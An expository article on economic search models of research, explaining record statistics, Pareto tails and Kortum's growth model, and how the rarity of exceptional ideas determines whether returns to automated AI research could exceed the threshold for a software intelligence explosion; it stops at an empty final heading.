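# Research as a search for better ideas, and whether the returns to AI research stay constant

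## What does it mean to treat research as drawing ideas from a distribution?

Search models of research are economic models in which researchers find new technologies by trial and error. Each trial produces an idea whose quality nobody knows in advance, and researchers keep only the best idea so far. Economists developed these models in the 1970s with plant breeding in mind and extended them to whole economies in the 1990s. The models are now relevant to forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), many of which depend on how fast the returns to AI research diminish. In a search model, that rate depends on how rare exceptional ideas are.

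### Where the models come from

*A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) starts from sugarcane breeding on Barbados, where breeders crossed cane plants, tested the seedlings and kept the few worth planting. One programme relied on random crossings and ran from 1880 to 1939. It produced ten important commercial varieties between 1902 and 1912, one between 1914 and 1928, and one more (plus three minor ones) by 1939. In 1929 the same station began a second programme, in which breeders chose the parent plants for the traits they wanted. It produced 14 commercially important varieties in ten years, but it also slowed down, from about 1,800 seedlings per variety for the first five to about 2,700 for the next nine. Over the same decade, breeders in the old programme tested 13,000 seedlings per success.

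Evenson and Kislev concluded that returns diminish as long as the search stays within one distribution, and recover when it moves to a new one. In their model, applied research means running some number of trials from a given distribution and adopting the best result if it beats the technology in use. Basic research changes the distribution by raising its average, widening its spread or opening up a new population to search. They worked the model out for the exponential distribution, in which good results get steadily rarer and the tenth trial of an experiment adds a tenth as much to the expected best result as the first. Eventually one more trial costs more than it is likely to bring in, and technology stands still unless basic research changes the distribution.

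Two later works applied the idea to the theory of economic growth. Bental and Peled (1996), in *The Accumulation of Wealth and the Cyclical Generation of New Technologies*, modeled a search for better techniques in a growing economy, where the decision to keep searching depends on current wealth and technology, and inventions arrive in cycles. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, used search to explain why American patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment grew sixfold. An earlier working paper, Kortum (1994), *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, credits Evenson and Kislev for the search model and Bental and Peled for the shape of the distribution.

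### Draws, the frontier and the tail function

In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) treats each idea tried as a *draw*, whose quality depends on chance. *Cumulative draws*, K, are the number of ideas tried so far, and the *frontier*, Z, is the quality of the best one. The *tail function* gives, for any quality x, the probability that a single draw exceeds x.

Suppose a laboratory tries ideas whose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. Its first six draws score 60, 30, 80, 10, 50 and 90. The frontier starts at 60, then rises to 80 on the third draw and 90 on the sixth. K is now 6 and Z is 90. The tail function at 90 equals 0.1, since a tenth of all ideas score higher, so the laboratory should expect to need about ten more draws to improve on that. At a frontier of 99, it would need about a hundred. Improvements get harder to find only because the frontier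 has risen, since the laboratory's skill and the supply of ideas are unchanged.

### How often a new best turns up

Anyone who knows the distribution can calculate the chance of an improvement from its tail function. Calculating the average chance doesn't require knowing the distribution. *Extremes and Records* (2019) gives the standard argument, which needs only symmetry. Among K independent draws from the same continuous distribution, exactly one is the best, because continuity rules out ties. By symmetry, the best draw is equally likely to be in any position, so the chance that the last one is the best, and therefore a new record, is 1/K.

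The first draw is a record by default, the second has a chance of one half and the third a chance of one third. The shape of the distribution drops out because, as *A record-driven growth process* (2008) points out, a record involves only inequalities: a draw either beats the earlier ones or it doesn't, and the margin is irrelevant. (Strictly, after K draws the next one has a chance of 1/(K+1). For large K the difference is negligible, and economists write 1/K.)

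The expected number of records is the sum of these chances. It is about 2.9 for ten draws, 7.5 for a thousand and only 14.4 for a million. Each doubling of K adds roughly 0.7 of a record.

The symmetry argument averages over all the ways in which the earlier draws could have gone. A real field of research stands at one particular frontier, which luck may have pushed unusually high or left unusually low. Jones shows that the rule survives this complication:

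- The frontier lies at or below x only if all K draws do, which has probability (1 − T(x))^K, where T is the tail function.
- Choose the x at which T(x) = m/K. The probability becomes (1 − m/K)^K, which approaches e^(−m) as K grows.
- The chance that the next draw beats the frontier is therefore 1/K multiplied by a random number whose average is 1, and that random number behaves in the same way for every continuous distribution.

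After a million draws, then, the next one has, on average, about a one-in-a-million chance of being an improvement. In roughly 14% of cases, the frontier is low enough that the chance exceeds two in a million. Jones compares the rule to weather records in Palo Alto. If daily temperatures were independent draws from one distribution, each of the K days on record would be equally likely to be the hottest.

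The Barbados sugarcane results do not fit the rule literally. The second programme used about 9,000 seedlings to find its first five varieties and about 24,000 more to find the next nine. Under the rule, we would expect those additional seedlings to produce between one and two new records, so the nine varieties cannot all have been new overall bests from one unchanging distribution. Perhaps the breeders were getting better at choosing parents, or perhaps a variety could succeed on one kind of soil without beating the best cane elsewhere. The figures support little more than the general claim that successes become rarer as a search goes on.

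### How large the new best is

The 1/K rule gives how often the frontier moves, but not how far. *Extreme value and record statistics in heavy-tailed processes with long-range memory* (2011) notes that many statistics about the timing of records are identical for all distributions, while results about the records' values generally depend on the distribution.

The table below grades the laboratory's six draws on two scales. A draw's rank, meaning the chance that another draw would do better, is the same on both. On the first scale, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The second has the tail function 1/x, so half of all ideas score above 2, a tenth above 10 and a thousandth above 1,000.

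| Draw | Chance that another draw does better | Quality, even spread from 0 to 100 | Quality, tail function 1/x | Record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60 | 2.5 | yes |
| 2 | 70% | 30 | 1.4 | no |
| 3 | 20% | 80 | 5 | yes |
| 4 | 90% | 10 | 1.1 | no |
| 5 | 50% | 50 | 2 | no |
| 6 | 10% | 90 | 10 | yes |

The records fall on the same draws in both columns, but the sixth draw improves the frontier by an eighth in the first column and doubles it in the second. This gap widens as the search continues. With the even spread, a record that beats 90 lands at 95 on average, and one that beats 99 lands at 99.5, so the gains shrink toward zero. With the tail function 1/x, half of all new records at least double the old frontier, whether it stood at 10 or at 10,000. Two fields could therefore hire the same number of researchers, try the same number of ideas and break records equally often, and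 one would stagnate while the other's frontier kept doubling.

### The returns parameter

Forecasters of AI progress mostly leave out individual draws and work with an equation that Charles Jones, who also wrote *Recipes and Economic Growth*, introduced in 1995. Economists call it the Jones law of motion:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−b)

Here A is the level of technology and dA/dt is how fast it rises. For AI, A usually stands for *software efficiency*, the AI performance from a fixed amount of computing power. R is the research effort at a given moment, and δ is a constant that sets the units.

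The exponent λ is the *duplication parameter*. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers working in parallel doubles the rate of progress. At λ = 0.5, it makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because the researchers repeat much of each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At b = 0, a constant research effort would raise A by the same percentage every year. At b = 1, it would raise A by the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage increase would shrink as A grew.

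The two exponents matter mainly through their ratio, r = λ/b. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls this ratio the returns to research effort, following the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, defines r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling all the research ever done on AI software makes the software four times as good if r is 2, and 1.4 times as good if r is 0.5.

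The two definitions agree, with a small qualification. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, integrates the law and finds that A^b grows in proportion to cumulative research, net of duplication. Without duplication (λ = 1), and once the starting level is negligible, doubling cumulative research doubles A^b. That multiplies A by 2^(1/b), which is r doublings. With duplication, the same result holds when research effort grows at a steady exponential rate, as it roughly has in many fields.

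### Why r = 1 is a threshold

The value of r becomes critical if AI systems take over AI research. Suppose that they do all of it and that the stock of computers stays fixed. Every doubling of software efficiency then lets the same machines run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is proportional to A. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, derive the consequence in three lines:

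1. dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−b), the law of motion.
2. R = kA for some constant k, because better software means more AI researchers on the same computers.
3. (1/A) dA/dt = δ k^λ A^(λ−b), after substituting the second line into the first and dividing by A.

The left-hand side of the third line is the growth rate of A. If λ is larger than b, then r is above 1 and the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates. At r = 1 the growth rate is constant, and below 1 it falls. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also puts the threshold at r = 1 and describes growth above it as hyperbolic, which means that A becomes infinite at a finite date in the model. Writers call this acceleration, with AI improving AI software on fixed hardware, a *software intelligence explosion*.

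Forethought illustrates the threshold with invented numbers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double software efficiency. After two months the computers can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed then keeps growing by half each time, every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and the number of doublings would grow without limit as the eight-month mark approaches. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the papers needed per doubling grow faster than the number of researchers in the first case and slower in the second. The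 first case corresponds to an r of about 0.63 and the second to about 1.7.

The second of the three lines is open to dispute because it treats research effort as a headcount. Tadepalli objects that this would mean enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than one of the field's leading researchers. Tadepalli therefore separates the efficiency of AI researchers from the range of tasks they can do, and derives a return for each. Both returns must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating.

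We also can't infer from the threshold how long r will keep its current value. Chan and colleagues and Forethought agree that r must eventually drop below 1, because any fixed stock of hardware has physical limits. Short of those limits, researchers usually treat r as constant. Forethought defends this partly by arguing that each new idea improves software by some proportion, such as a twofold gain in efficiency, and partly by analogy with industries whose costs have fallen by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. But Forethought concedes that the evidence is mostly speculative or indirect, and lists constant r among the assumptions that could overturn its analysis if wrong.

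Assuming that r is constant means assuming something about the distribution of ideas. If each unit of research effort is one draw, cumulative research is K and the level of technology is the frontier Z. A constant r then means that doubling K multiplies Z by the same factor after a thousand draws as after a billion. The 1/K rule doesn't guarantee this, because it gives only how often records occur, and the factor also depends on how large they are.

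## How did Kortum get steady growth from random search?

In Kortum's models, each new record raises the frontier by the same percentage on average, so doubling the number of draws always has the same percentage effect. Kortum started from American statistics that the growth theories of the early 1990s could not explain, rather than from that assumption.

### The puzzle

According to the data in Kortum's 1994 paper, the number of research scientists and engineers in American industry rose from about 229,000 in 1957 to 720,000 in 1989, or 3.6% a year. Over the same period, manufacturing productivity (output from given amounts of labour and capital) grew by about 2% a year, and the number of successful patent applications by domestic inventors fluctuated with little upward trend. The sixfold rise in research employment that Kortum cites in the 1997 article covers a longer period.

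France, Germany and the United Kingdom also showed no trend in patents granted to their own residents between 1952 and 1990, though Japan did. A shift of research towards industries that rarely patent could not explain the pattern, because patents per dollar of research had fallen in every American manufacturing industry with usable data.

Productivity growth had neither risen nor faded, though economists' assumptions about invention implied that it should have done one or the other. Most growth models of the time made inventions proportional to the number of researchers, so tripling the researchers should have tripled the rate of invention and raised productivity growth. Other economists treated past patents as a stock of knowledge and assumed that productivity grew in step with it. A stock that gains the same number of patents every year grows by an ever smaller percentage, so productivity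 growth should have faded.

One possible explanation is that inventors had begun patenting a smaller share of their inventions. Kortum had concluded in an earlier study that this must be part of the explanation, but survey answers from research managers did not support it. The 1994 model assumes that inventors kept patenting the same share and that patentable inventions became harder to find.

### From ideas to patents

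Kortum's economy has a large number of goods, each with its own frontier. Researchers have ideas at random times, at a fixed average rate. Each idea applies to one randomly chosen good, and its quality is drawn from a distribution that never changes. If the idea beats the best existing version of that good, the researcher gets a patent and can sell the improved good until somebody else beats it. Otherwise the idea earns nothing. Researchers cannot aim at goods that have seen little progress. Kortum calls this assumption strong and makes it to keep the model manageable.

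Let K now stand for the average number of ideas tried so far per good. New ideas arrive at the rate dK/dt, and each has an average chance of 1/K of beating the frontier, so:

patents per good per year = (dK/dt) × (1/K)

The right-hand side is the growth rate of K. If the number of researchers keeps growing by 4% a year, the stock of past ideas eventually grows by 4% a year too, and each good receives 0.04 patents a year. This patent rate is the same whether the economy has a thousand researchers or a million. Each new researcher adds ideas, but the larger stock of past ideas lowers everyone's chance of success by just enough to offset them.

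Like the 1/K rule behind it, the result holds for any continuous distribution, and the approximation is accurate once there have been about 20 ideas for each good. We therefore can't infer anything about the tail from a constant flow of patents from a growing number of researchers. The tail does matter for steady productivity growth, the other half of the puzzle.

### The frontier across many goods

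The number of ideas for any one good follows a Poisson distribution with mean K, the usual pattern for independent events that arrive at random. The number of ideas better than some quality x is also Poisson, with mean K × T(x), where T is the tail function. A good's frontier lies below x only if the good has had no such idea, which has probability e^(−K T(x)). Jones (2004), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, makes the same Poisson assumption and points out that the formula is exact for any amount of research, whereas the usual theory of extremes needs K to be large.

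The shape that Kortum borrowed from Bental and Peled is the *Pareto distribution*:

T(x) = x^(−η), for x of at least 1

The constant η is the *tail index*. Raising x by 1% lowers the tail function by about η percent, whatever the starting value of x. A lower index means a thicker tail. The tail function in the laboratory example, 1/x, has η = 1. At η = 2, a quarter of all ideas score above 2 and 1 in 100 score above 10.

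With this tail, the probability that a good's frontier lies below x becomes e^(−K x^(−η)). This is the Fréchet distribution, one of the three *extreme value distributions* to which the best of many draws, suitably rescaled, can converge. *Technology and the Global Economy* (Eaton and Kortum, 2024) reviews how economists have since used it to build models of trade and growth.

K and x enter the formula only through the product K x^(−η), so doubling K raises every percentile of the frontier by the same factor, 2^(1/η). With η = 2 and 100 ideas per good, half of all goods have a frontier above 12, and a tenth have one above 31. With 200 ideas per good, those figures rise to 17 and 44. Every percentile rises by the same 41%, so the relative gap between leading and lagging goods stays constant as the economy grows.

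### How much a patent improves a good

Suppose the best version of a good has quality z, and a new idea beats it. The chance that the new quality is more than y times the old one is T(yz)/T(z) = y^(−η), which doesn't depend on z. At η = 2, a quarter of all patents at least double the quality of the good they improve.

The same tail determines the average improvement. The ratio of new quality to old averages η/(η − 1), so the average gain is 1/(η − 1). *Innovation as a search process*, a teaching note on Kortum's model, derives the same result. The average gain is 50% at η = 3 and 100% at η = 2, and it grows without limit as η falls towards 1. Eaton and Kortum note that a Pareto distribution has an infinite mean when its index, here η, is 1 or below. The median exists for every positive index. At η = 2 the median gain is 41%, well below the average, because a few very large improvements pull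 the average up.

Kortum measures productivity by the geometric mean of the frontiers, which works with logarithms and so keeps enormous improvements from dominating. The logarithm of the improvement ratio averages 1/η. Multiplying this by the number of patents per good gives the growth formula:

growth rate of productivity = (growth rate of K) / η

Jones reaches the same formula without the Poisson assumption when the number of draws is large, and interprets η as the rate at which good ideas get harder to find. Growth is slower than the patent rate times the average gain of 1/(η − 1) because patents don't fall evenly on all goods. They fall mostly on goods with a low frontier, which is easier to beat, and a given percentage gain on those goods adds less to the economy's average. Where the ordinary average of the frontiers exists, it also grows at the growth rate of K, divided by η.

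In terms of the returns parameter, doubling cumulative research multiplies productivity by 2^(1/η), so r is constant and equals 1/η.

### An example with numbers

Suppose an economy has 1,000 goods, a tail index of 2, and 4,000 researchers who each try one idea a year. The number of researchers has been growing by 4% a year for a long time, which doubles it about every 17 years. Together with their predecessors, these researchers have tried 100,000 ideas, or 100 per good.

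| Years from start | Researchers | Ideas tried per good | Average chance that an idea succeeds | Patents a year | Productivity (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 40 | 100 |
| 17 | 8,000 | 200 | 1 in 200 | 40 | 141 |
| 35 | 16,000 | 400 | 1 in 400 | 40 | 200 |
| 52 | 32,000 | 800 | 1 in 800 | 40 | 283 |

The 40 patents a year amount to 0.04 per good, and each raises the logarithm of quality by 0.5 on average, so productivity grows by 2% a year throughout. The average researcher needs 100 years to find a patentable idea in the first row and 800 years in the last, but the average idea still improves quality by the same percentage. Kortum set out to explain these three trends.

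### What happens when the number of researchers stops growing

Suppose the number of researchers stops growing in year 35 and stays at 16,000. They still try 16 ideas per good every year, but those 16 are a shrinking fraction of all the ideas tried so far. After 25 more years, that total has reached 800 per good, the patent count has fallen from 40 a year to 20, and productivity growth has fallen from 2% to 1%. By 75 years after the number of researchers stopped growing, productivity growth is down to 0.5%.

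Productivity in this example rises without limit, but more and more slowly. It took 35 years to double while the number of researchers was growing, but the first doubling after the freeze takes 75 years and the next takes 300. This slowdown follows from the growth formula, because a constant number of researchers cannot keep K growing at a constant percentage rate. *Innovation as a search process* attributes the slowdown to researchers searching the same distribution even after the state of the art has advanced, and removes it by letting the distribution move up with the frontier.

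People in Kortum's model choose whether to do research by comparing the wage of an ordinary job with the chance of a valuable patent. Patents get harder to find, but with a growing population each one applies to a larger market, so its value rises exactly as fast as the cost of finding it. A constant share of people therefore choose research. Growth in the workforce's skill can take the place of population growth in the model. Without either, the market no longer grows to offset the rising difficulty, and the economy ends up with no researchers and no productivity growth.

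Jones found an exception in which a constant number of researchers can produce exponential growth if the logarithm of quality, rather than quality itself, has a Pareto tail with an index of 1. Kortum missed this case because his 1997 article relies on the standard theory of extremes, which does not cover tails that thick. Jones treats the case as a mathematical illustration rather than a realistic model, partly because it implies far more inequality in firm size than economists observe.

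### Why the tail has to be Pareto

Kortum had an empirical reason, beyond convenience, for using the Pareto distribution. Patents arrived at a constant rate and productivity grew at a constant percentage rate. If inventors patented a fixed share of their improvements, the average patent must have brought the same percentage improvement in 1989 as in 1957, even though technology had advanced a good deal. Kortum asked which distributions can produce improvements whose percentage sizes do not depend on the existing technology.

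Suppose all ideas have a quality of at least 1, and a fraction p of them exceed 2. A good that starts at quality 1 then has a chance p that its next patent at least doubles its quality. A good that has reached 2 must have the same chance, so a fraction p of the ideas above 2 must also be above 4. T(4) is therefore p², and by the same reasoning T(8) is p³. Every doubling of quality must cut the number of remaining ideas by the same factor.

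The argument applies to any other ratio as well as to doubling, which gives the general condition

T(xy) = T(x) × T(y)

for all x and y of at least 1. The only continuous tail functions that satisfy it and fall towards zero are those of the form x^(−η), the Pareto family. An exponential tail fails, because under it the average improvement is a constant absolute amount. The frontier then rises along a straight line when K grows exponentially, and its percentage growth rate sinks towards zero.

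Jones described the Pareto assumption, at least for the upper tail, as the only way to get exponential growth in this kind of model. But the proof assumes that the distribution stays fixed and that the number of draws grows at a steady exponential rate. Jones later got steady growth from thin tails by letting researchers evaluate combinations of ingredients, because the number of combinations grows much faster than exponentially.

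The proof also requires a constant flow of patents. Jones illustrates the prediction with 40,000 valuable new ideas in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, but argues from later data that the flow has risen. Even in 1994, the flat trend depended on leaving out foreign inventors. Kortum excluded them on the ground that most of their patents did not come from American research, and acknowledged that the total number of patents granted in the United States had a clear upward trend. Kortum inferred the Pareto tail from national totals and noted that a direct test would need data on the quality of individual ideas, which he did not measure.

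### How the model fared against American data

In his 1994 paper, Kortum also checked the model against a figure he had not used to build it, the share of the country's human resources that goes into research. Spending on industrial research was 3.0% of employee compensation in 1957 and 3.3% in 1989. In the model, a thicker tail raises this share because a typical patent is a larger improvement, so its owner can charge a higher price and more people take up research.

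The growth formula gives a first estimate of the tail. Productivity in private business grew by 1.3% a year and the number of researchers by 3.6%, so 1/η is 0.36 and the tail index is about 2.8. Manufacturing productivity grew faster, which gives 0.55 and an index of 1.8. With 1/η at 0.36, the model predicts that 14% of human resources go into research, about four times the real share. Even that assumes people discount future profits at 11% a year. At 5.4%, the predicted share is 27%.

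Kortum then took 1/η from statistical studies that compared productivity with the stock of past research. Most of them found that a 10% larger stock was associated with at most 1% higher productivity, which means 1/η is 0.10 or less.

| Source of the tail estimate | 1/η | Tail index | Discount rate | Predicted research share | Annual growth due to research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of business productivity | 0.36 | 2.8 | 11% | 14.1% | 1.3% |
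| Statistical studies, upper value | 0.10 | 10 | 11% | 4.0% | 0.36% |
| Statistical studies, lower value | 0.05 | 20 | 7% | 3.2% | 0.18% |

The lower two rows come close to the actual 3.3%, but in them industrial research accounts for only 10–20% of productivity growth. The theory set out to explain growth through research, yet it matches the amount of research only when most of the growth comes from outside the model.

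Kortum also suggested a way to keep the thick tail. Inventors in the model lose their profits only when somebody finds a better idea, whereas real inventors also face imitators. Few people will do research if they expect to keep little of what their ideas are worth, even where exceptional ideas are common. Patent renewals offer some support for this explanation. The model implies that 3.6% of the patents from a given year lose their value annually, but owners of German patents give them up at more than 10% a year once the patents are five years old, and the French and British rates are also high. Kortum did not build imitation into the model, so it is unclear how much of the fourfold gap imitation would close.

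Data on individual companies cannot be used to estimate the tail index. A company's average quality rises when it introduces better goods, and also when competitors displace its worst ones. In Kortum's model, these two effects combine so that a company's expected productivity growth is the same however much research it does. A comparison across companies would therefore find no return to research, even if research caused all the economy's growth. Totals for the whole economy do contain information about the tail index, and totals for whole industries probably do too.

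The 1994 exercise therefore only narrows 1/η to between 0.05 and 0.55. Doubling the total amount of past research raises productivity by 3.5% at the lower end of that range and 46% at the upper end. In the model, returns to research diminish at a constant rate, but the American data of the time were not enough to determine that rate to within a factor of ten.

### What changed in the 1997 article

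In the 1994 paper, research does not change the distributions from which ideas come. The model therefore has no *spillovers*, which occur when past research improves the distribution for later ideas. Kortum left them out for simplicity and did not claim that they were unimportant. Without them, the model implies that a market economy does too much research. In the version with a 14% research share, a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would choose 12%. Patent holders charge more than their goods cost to make, so production workers earn less than the value of what they produce, and research looks too attractive by comparison. Kortum expected spillovers to reverse this result.

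In the 1997 article, research can improve the distributions from which ideas are drawn. Kortum reports that its calibration, which uses four parameters, implies a social return to research of more than 20%. With Pareto tails, productivity growth is still proportional to growth in the research stock, and population growth still drives the growth of research. Eaton and Kortum group the article with Jones's 1995 law of motion, noting that growth in both comes from an expanding workforce.

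Spillovers change how to interpret the growth figures. In the 1994 model, productivity growth divided by the growth of research equals 1/η. If research also shifts the distribution, the same ratio reflects the combined effect of the tail and the shift. An economy with a fairly thin tail and strong spillovers can therefore show the same steady growth as one with a thick tail and no spillovers.

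## How does the rarity of exceptional ideas decide how fast returns diminish?

Kortum's growth formula gives the returns to research for distributions with a Pareto tail. A theorem by Jones extends the calculation to every continuous distribution and any schedule of research. The theorem implies that returns depend on how steeply the tail function falls at the current frontier, and stay constant only along a Pareto tail.

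### The theorem

After K draws, the chance that the next one beats the frontier, T(Z), is a random number divided by K. Jones's theorem shows that as K grows, the probability that this number, K × T(Z), is at least m approaches e^(−m), whatever the shape of T. Its distribution therefore approaches the exponential distribution with an average of 1.

Jones also explains why the theorem needs so few assumptions. If we grade each draw by the share of all ideas that would beat it, the grades are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for any continuous distribution. T(Z) is the lowest of the K grades, so it doesn't depend on the distribution's shape.

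The limit is close to the exact probability even for small searches. With ten draws and m = 1, the exact probability is 35% and the limit is 37%.

Since T(Z) is around 1/K, the typical frontier is roughly the quality that one idea in K exceeds, which after a million draws is the one-in-a-million level. The actual frontier varies with luck, and in nine searches out of ten K × T(Z) ends up between 0.05 and 3. With the tail function 1/x, that range puts the frontier after a million draws anywhere from about 330,000 to 19 million. With a normal distribution, the same range puts it between 4.5 and 5.3 standard deviations above the mean, a much smaller spread.

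### From draws to returns

The *tail elasticity*, η(x), is the percentage by which the tail function falls when quality x rises by 1%. It is constant for a Pareto tail, where it equals the tail index, but changes with x for other tails.

Hold luck fixed, so that K × T(Z) keeps the same value as the search goes on. If K rises by 1%, T(Z) must then fall by 1%. Each 1% rise in Z lowers T(Z) by η(Z) percent, so Z has to rise by 1/η(Z) percent. In symbols:

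1. log K + log T(Z) = constant
2. d log K − η(Z) × d log Z = 0
3. d log Z / d log K = 1/η(Z)

Without duplication, the left-hand side of the third line is the returns parameter r at that point in the search. If a 1% rise in quality makes ideas 2% rarer, then 1% more draws raise the frontier by half a percent. (A single field's frontier stands still between records and then jumps, so the formula describes the typical path, or the average over many fields.)

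For r to stay constant, η must be the same at every quality the search passes through. The graph of log T against log x is then a straight line with slope −η, so T(x) is proportional to x^(−η), a Pareto tail. Kortum derived the Pareto family by requiring that the percentage size of an improvement never depend on the existing technology. In the elasticity argument, it follows from constant returns alone, without any assumption about patents or the growth of research. The distribution of ordinary ideas is irrelevant, since only the part of the tail around the frontier enters the formula.

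The Jones law of motion follows directly. Suppose researchers try new ideas at the rate dK/dt = c R^λ, where c is a constant and λ is the duplication parameter. With a Pareto tail, the typical frontier satisfies K = Z^η. Then:

1. (1/Z) dZ/dt = (1/η) × (1/K) dK/dt, because 1% more draws raise Z by 1/η percent.
2. (1/Z) dZ/dt = (c/η) R^λ Z^(−η), after substituting for dK/dt and K.
3. dZ/dt = (c/η) R^λ Z^(1−η), after multiplying by Z.

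The third line is the Jones law with b = η, so r = λ/η. The exponent b, which describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, is therefore equal to the tail index η when the search is from a fixed distribution.

The law changes with the shape of the tail. For example, an exponential tail with an average of 1 leads to dZ/dt = c R^λ e^(−Z), in which difficulty rises exponentially with the level of technology. A forecaster who fitted the Jones law to such a field would find b near 8 when the frontier was at 7, and near 15 when it was at 14. Each fit might look good over a short period but would overpredict progress in the next.

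### What an r above 1 implies about ideas

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion require r = λ/η to be above 1. Because λ is at most 1, the tail index η must then be below 1. This is a strong condition, since a Pareto distribution with an index that low has an infinite mean.

The condition also constrains the size of individual discoveries. With a Pareto tail and no duplication, the median record multiplies the frontier by 2^(1/η), or 2^r, as much as doubling all past research would. Half of all records at least double the frontier at r = 1, and 57% do at r = 1.25. Duplication implies an even thicker tail for a given r. If λ is 0.5, an r of 1.25 requires a tail index of 0.4, and about three quarters of records would at least double the frontier.

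A field could still progress smoothly under these assumptions, because it may consist of many components that jump at different times, like the goods in Kortum's economy. But the jumps within each component would have to be that large. If most improvements to a technology's components are small, independent draws from one fixed distribution cannot produce an r above 1, and high returns must come from something else, such as spillovers or combinations of ideas.

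### The frontier along other tails

The next table gives the typical frontier for eight distributions. The normal has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the exponential has a mean of 1. A lognormal quantity has a normally distributed logarithm, and it arises when many independent factors multiply together. Demographers use the Gompertz distribution for human lifespans, and its tail is thinner than the normal's. In the log-Pareto distribution, the logarithm of quality has a Pareto tail, here with an index of 1.

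| Distribution of quality | After 1,000 draws | After a million | After a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-Pareto | a 435-digit number | 434,295 digits | 434 million digits |
| Pareto, index 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Pareto, index 2 | 32 | 1,000 | 31,623 |
| Lognormal | 22 | 116 | 403 |
| Exponential | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| Normal | 3.1 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Gompertz | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
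| Even spread from 0 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 0.999999999 |

Each row has its own units, so values can only be compared within a row. As the number of draws rises from a thousand to a billion, the frontier grows by a factor of 1,000 with a Pareto index of 2, 18 with the lognormal, 3 with the exponential and less than 2 with the normal.

The second table gives r at the same three points, assuming no duplication. Here r is the percentage rise in the frontier from 1% more draws.

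| Distribution of quality | Tail elasticity at quality x | r after 1,000 draws | r after a million | r after a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-Pareto | 1/log x | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Pareto, index 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pareto, index 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lognormal | roughly log x | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Exponential | x | 0.14 | 0.072 | 0.048 |
| Normal | roughly x² | 0.096 | 0.043 | 0.027 |
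| Gompertz | x e^x | 0.061 | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| Even spread from 0 to 1 | x/(1 − x) | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 |

Returns are constant only in the Pareto rows. They rise in the log-Pareto row because the logarithm of the frontier grows in proportion to the number of draws. Constant research effort then produces constant percentage growth, which is the Jones law with b = 0. No Pareto tail can produce that law, because the tail index would have to be zero and the tail function would then never fall.

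In the exponential row, r equals 1 divided by the natural logarithm of K. It halves between a thousand and a million draws, and halves again only at a trillion. In the normal row, r declines similarly but is roughly half as large. Most of the decline in r therefore comes early in a search. Someone who began measuring an exponential field after its billionth draw would see r fall by only a tenth as total draws rose tenfold, and could easily mistake it for a constant.

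A thin tail would be easier to detect from the low level of r than from its decline. After a billion draws from an exponential distribution, r is about 0.05, far below the threshold of 1.

The lognormal is harder to tell from a Pareto tail, because its r depends on how widely quality varies. The table assumes a standard deviation of 1 for the logarithm of quality. With a standard deviation of 4, r is four times as large, at 1.19 after a thousand draws, 0.81 after a million and 0.65 after a billion. It would fall below the threshold after about 12,000 draws. A forecaster who measured r correctly at a thousand draws and then held it constant would expect the frontier to rise about 3,700-fold by the millionth draw, but it would actually rise about 780-fold.

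### When to stop searching

The tail also determines how long it is worth searching. *Sequential Search with Planning* (2026) compares two searchers whose draws have the same average quality and the same costs, one drawing from an exponential distribution and the other from a Pareto distribution. A searcher should continue as long as the expected improvement from one more draw exceeds its cost. When the best draw so far is already very good, the expected improvement is larger with the Pareto distribution.

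Suppose an exponential and a Pareto distribution both have an average of 2, and the Pareto has an index of 2. At a frontier of 2, the next draw adds an average of 0.74 under the exponential and 0.5 under the Pareto, so the thin-tailed exponential is better to search at first. At a frontier of 10, the average gains are 0.013 and 0.1. If a draw costs 0.05 in the same units, the exponential searcher should stop at about 7.4 and the Pareto searcher at 20. If draws become a hundred times cheaper, the stopping points rise to 16.6 and 2,000. Cheaper research is therefore worth far more where exceptional ideas are less rare.

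### Three classes of extremes

We can rescale the best of K draws by subtracting one number that depends on K and dividing by another. If the result settles into a fixed distribution as K grows, that distribution must be one of three types. The Fréchet type, which appears in Kortum's model, arises when the tail of the original distribution is Pareto or comes to resemble it. The Gumbel type arises from a large group that includes the lognormal, exponential, normal and Gompertz distributions. The third type arises from distributions with an upper limit, such as the uniform distribution.

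As a search continues, r approaches a positive constant for the Fréchet type and zero for the other two. But we can infer little from the type about r at any particular stage. The lognormal and the Gompertz are both of the Gumbel type, yet after a million draws the lognormal's r is eight times the Gompertz's.

The log-Pareto falls outside all three classes, but Jones notes that the theorem about K × T(Z) still covers it.

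### Steady growth from thin tails

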